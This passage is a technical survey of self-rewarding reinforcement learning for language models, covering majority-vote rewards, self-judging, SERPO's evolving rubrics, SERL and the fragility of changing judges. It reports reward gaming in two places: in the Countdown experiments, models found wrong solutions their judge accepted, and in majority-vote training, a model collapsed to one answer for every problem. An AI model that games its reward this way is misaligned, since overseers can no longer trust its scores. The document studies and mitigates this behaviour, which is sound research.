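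For open-ended tasks, an answer's probability is a poor guide to its quality. For example, models often produce the clichéd comparison of time to a river. Ou and colleagues tested RLSC, which rewards a model's confidence and had worked in mathematics. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it left Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate almost unchanged, at 52.1%. They suggest that concentrating on the most likely answers conflicts with writing varied and creative ones.

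### Rewarding the majority answer

In mathematics, a program can label each problem with the model's most common answer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, its accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at roughly double its starting level. For two of the three sets of training problems, that peak was about as high as when the model trained on the true answers. The third set, which had 17,398 harder problems, led to the collapse. With that set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about three-quarters of the level that training on the true answers eventually reached.

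The reward depends only on agreement among the model's attempts. If 20 of 32 attempts at a problem share a wrong answer, those 20 earn the reward and any correct attempts earn nothing. At first, the majority was right often enough that rewarding agreement also improved accuracy. But the model eventually gave the same answer to every problem, which guarantees agreement.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid or delay this. One was to stop training at the peak, which they could locate with a small outside signal by holding back 1% of the problems with their true answers. Another, which needs no labels, was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, identified by how often the model's own answers agreed.

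They also tried using the starting model's majority answers as fixed labels throughout training. This made training much more stable, with about the same accuracy as updated labels gave. The starting model had apparently supplied most of the useful information, and updating the labels mainly added a risk of collapse.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* has the model write the problems too. A proposer earns a reward for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and a solver earns one for agreeing with the majority answer. Accuracy improved in arithmetic, algebra and programming. In programming, however, the proposer can write tests for a computer to run, so that improvement may come partly from an outside signal.

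Training with verified rewards, which depend on checked answers, still gives better results in mathematics than training without labels. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) compares training methods on eight benchmarks. One model averaged about 27% with each of two label-free methods, Self-Harmony and Co-Reward, and 34% with verified rewards. Most of the difference came from mathematics. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model scored about 5% with each label-free method and 18% with verified rewards. On tests of science and general knowledge, it did slightly better with Self-Harmony than with verified rewards.

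### Rewarding answers that the model calls correct

The judge can also assess each solution separately. RLSR, the method in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), used a fixed copy of Qwen 2.5 7B to label another copy's solutions correct or incorrect. The judge saw the question and the final solution but not the surrounding explanation, which might have influenced its verdict.

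One task was Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. The researchers tried four judging prompts. With the three less explicit ones, the model found wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its self-assigned reward rose without a matching rise in its true score. With the most explicit prompt, accuracy improved by about 20%, much as it did when a program checked the solutions.

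The judge needed no answer key during training, but the researchers used a formal checker to find out which prompts were failing. No such checker exists for essays or hypotheses, so researchers would be unable to tell from a rising reward whether the prompt was good or bad.

On simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of incorrect solutions and rejected about 10% of correct ones, but the model still improved. In another experiment, the model wrote variations on integration problems, solved them and learned from the fixed copy's verdicts. Its score on the qualifying test for the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest, rose by 8% to 43%, then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues suspect that the fixed judge had begun to limit further improvement.

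A better judge gave a much larger gain. With GPT-4o as judge, a version of Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning rose from 50% to 67% on the same contest. GPT-4o itself scored 42%, so it was judging a model that was better at the task. Integrals suit this method because anyone can check a proposed answer by differentiating it, which is usually much easier than finding it.

### SERPO's changing rubrics

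Open-ended answers can't be checked by majority vote or by a simple test like differentiation. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses rubrics that a model writes for each prompt and revises as the answers improve. Training used no reference answers, human ratings or stronger judges. One copy of the starting model answers the prompts and is trained, while two other copies, which write the rubrics and judge the answers, stay frozen.

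Training repeats these steps:

1. The rubric writer reads a prompt and lists up to eight criteria, covering both good qualities and mistakes.
2. The learning model writes eight answers. For each criterion, the judge points to evidence in the answer and then gives a verdict of true or false.
3. The program turns the probabilities of the two verdicts into a score, P(true) / (P(true) + P(false)). If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. For a criterion that describes a mistake, the program subtracts the score from 1.
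4. A weighted average of these scores ranks the answers. The program stores three of them in archives of good, normal and bad answers, choosing the three that maximise (G − N)(N − B)(G − B), where the letters stand for their scores. This favours answers that are far apart and evenly spaced.
5. On every third visit to a prompt, the rubric writer compares the archived answers and proposes up to five new criteria.
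6. The program measures how well each criterion separates the archives, and deletes those that repeatedly rank near the bottom.
7. The remaining criteria give the final scores, and GRPO trains the model on them.

The measure in the sixth step is

usefulness = 4 × variance of the criterion's scores × max(0, (C − D) / number of pairs).

C is the number of pairs of archived answers that the criterion ranks in the same order as the archives, and D is the number it ranks in the opposite order. A criterion that every answer meets is useless for training, however important it is, because its scores don't vary.

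In one example, a woman in the last three months of pregnancy asks about headaches that won't go away. An early criterion is whether the answer recommends seeing a clinician. Once most answers do, that criterion no longer separates them. Later criteria require the answer to recommend a same-day assessment and checks of blood pressure and urine protein, and to give warning signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy.

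The procedure is partly circular, because the judge's own scores decide which answers count as good. Suppose the starting model wrongly treats a certain test as necessary. Answers recommending the test will then tend to enter the good archive, and a criterion that rewards the test will separate the archives well. Selection keeps the criteria that agree with the judge's earlier verdicts, so it can make those verdicts more detailed but can't show whether they are true.

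### What SERPO gained

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on questions about medical advice (from HealthBench) or research (from ResearchQA). GPT-5.1 then graded their new answers to the same questions using the official rubrics, which the models had not seen. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Training | HealthBench, 4B | HealthBench, 9B | ResearchQA, 4B | ResearchQA, 9B |
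|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 68.6 |
| Reward for the most common recommendation | 34.3 | 53.8 | 57.9 | 67.4 |
| Reward for commonly made claims | 43.7 | 60.9 | 69.4 | 79.5 |
| SERPO | 49.8 | 65.3 | 77.6 | 83.2 |
| Stronger judge with the official rubric | 56.1 | 68.4 | 82.7 | 90.2 |

SERPO did best of the methods without outside help, but a much simpler method achieved 60% to 79% of its gain. It broke 16 answers into separate claims and rewarded each answer for including the claims that appeared in at least half of the answers. A model's answers to a medical question apparently contain different pieces of good advice, and much of the improvement comes from learning to include them all in one answer.

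The final grader was GPT-5.1, a language model, and no people rated the answers. It graded with HealthBench criteria written by doctors, which SERPO's Qwen judge did not have. It might still share some of that judge's biases, such as favoring answers that mention every possible warning sign.

Two of the transfer tests have answer keys, so their scores don't depend on a judge's opinion. The models trained on HealthBench improved by 0.9 and 1.5 points on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The models trained on ResearchQA improved by 6.1 and 2.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, where 6.1 points is 12 of the 198 hard science questions. On two further tests, graded by GPT-5.1, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.9 points. All eight transfer results were positive, which makes it unlikely that the models only learned to please a judge. Most of these gains were far smaller than the 15 to 21 points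 gained on the questions used for training.

### Length and the parts of SERPO

Longer answers can meet more criteria, so length might explain some of the improvement. The table shows the 4B model's results on HealthBench when Wang and colleagues changed one part of SERPO at a time. Length is relative to the untrained model and averaged over three tests.

| Version | HealthBench | Length |
|---|---|---|
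| Full SERPO | 49.8 | 1.38 |
| True-or-false verdicts without probabilities | 46.7 | 1.44 |
| Archives not updated | 44.0 | 1.55 |
| Rubric writer also trained | 43.8 | 1.94 |
| Rubrics not updated | 43.5 | 2.29 |
| Judge also trained | 43.2 | 1.76 |
| Answering model not trained | 32.1 | 1.31 |

Full SERPO wrote shorter answers than every other version that trained the answering model, so length doesn't explain its lead over them. In the last row, the untrained model used the changing rubrics as guidance while it wrote, and its answers became 31% longer but scored no higher than before (32.1 against 32.3), so length alone probably explains little of SERPO's gain. A more direct test would be to ask the untrained model for answers 38% longer.

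Training with the original rubrics and never updating them still gave about 64% of the full gain, so the frozen model's first idea of a good answer was already useful. Verdict probabilities helped because plain true-or-false verdicts often tie, and GRPO can't distinguish between answers with equal scores. Wang and colleagues evaluated each trained model three times but appear to have trained each version only once, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one version is better.

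SERPO did not collapse during the training periods tested. Extending training on HealthBench by half raised the score by another 3.6%. After training switched to ResearchQA for another 30 passes through the data, the model scored higher on HealthBench than it had before the switch.

### Training the judge as well

In SERL, a single model writes the answers, judges them and learns to do both. It writes four answers to each prompt and compares every pair four times, swapping the order in half of the comparisons. An answer's reward is its share of wins. The model also receives a reward for each verdict, +1 if the answer it chose ranks above the other in the overall results and −1 if it ranks below.

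To control length, Ou and colleagues counted only pairs whose lengths differed by less than about 20%, and gave shorter winners more credit. The average summary was about 600 tokens with this rule, but grew past 1,000 within a few rounds of training without it.

After training, Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, while its answers became slightly shorter. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model's summaries had a 62.8% win rate against the original model's, and its stories had a 61.5% win rate. The summaries were 12% longer and the stories 21% longer, so length may have contributed to those win rates. Language models gave all the verdicts in these evaluations. Ou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with GPT-4 Turbo's and found them similar, but two models from the same company may favor the same kinds of answers.

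Like the majority vote in mathematics, the reward for judging can reinforce consistent errors. A judge that always preferred answers with headings would be perfectly consistent and receive the full reward. SERL's reported gains came within a few dozen training steps, which may be too few for such a problem to appear.

Training the judge nevertheless seemed to help. Without the reward for judging, the length-adjusted win rate reached only 54.5%. This result isn't directly comparable with SERPO's, where training the judge lowered the score. In SERL, the judge shares its parameters with the generator, so it changes during training whether or not its verdicts earn a reward. Ou and colleagues compared two changing judges and did not try a frozen one.

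### Frozen and changing judges

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to give safe answers, using the method from *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They had GPT-5 assess both the model's answers and its verdicts. At the start, the model's verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. After three rounds, the quality of its answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%.

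The researchers then deliberately reversed some of the correct verdicts. Lowering the agreement to 80.6% almost eliminated the gain, leaving 0.3 points. At 72.1% agreement, quality fell by 13.3 points, although the judge was still right far more often than wrong. At 17.0%, quality fell to 11.6%.

Most of the damage came from the judge changing along with the generator. With 72.1% agreement, quality fell by 12.8 points after the first round when the judge kept changing, but by only 0.1 points when it was frozen from then on. The same parameters produce both answers and verdicts, so learning from a wrong verdict can make later verdicts worse. Learning from good verdicts can likewise improve the judge, which may be why Yuan and colleagues saw their model's judging improve slightly.

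Even without deliberate errors in its verdicts, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4% after three rounds of training on them. At the start, its verdicts had agreed with GPT-5's 71.8% of the time, but Zhu and colleagues found that the level of agreement needed for improvement depends on the model and the task. Finding that level for a new task therefore requires some trusted verdicts.

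Training can't corrupt a frozen judge, but the generator can start producing outputs that the judge doesn't assess well. The judge that Lin and colleagues used to predict experimental results needed new results to stay accurate as the generator changed. A judge of essays or medical advice would similarly need a regular supply of new ratings from people.
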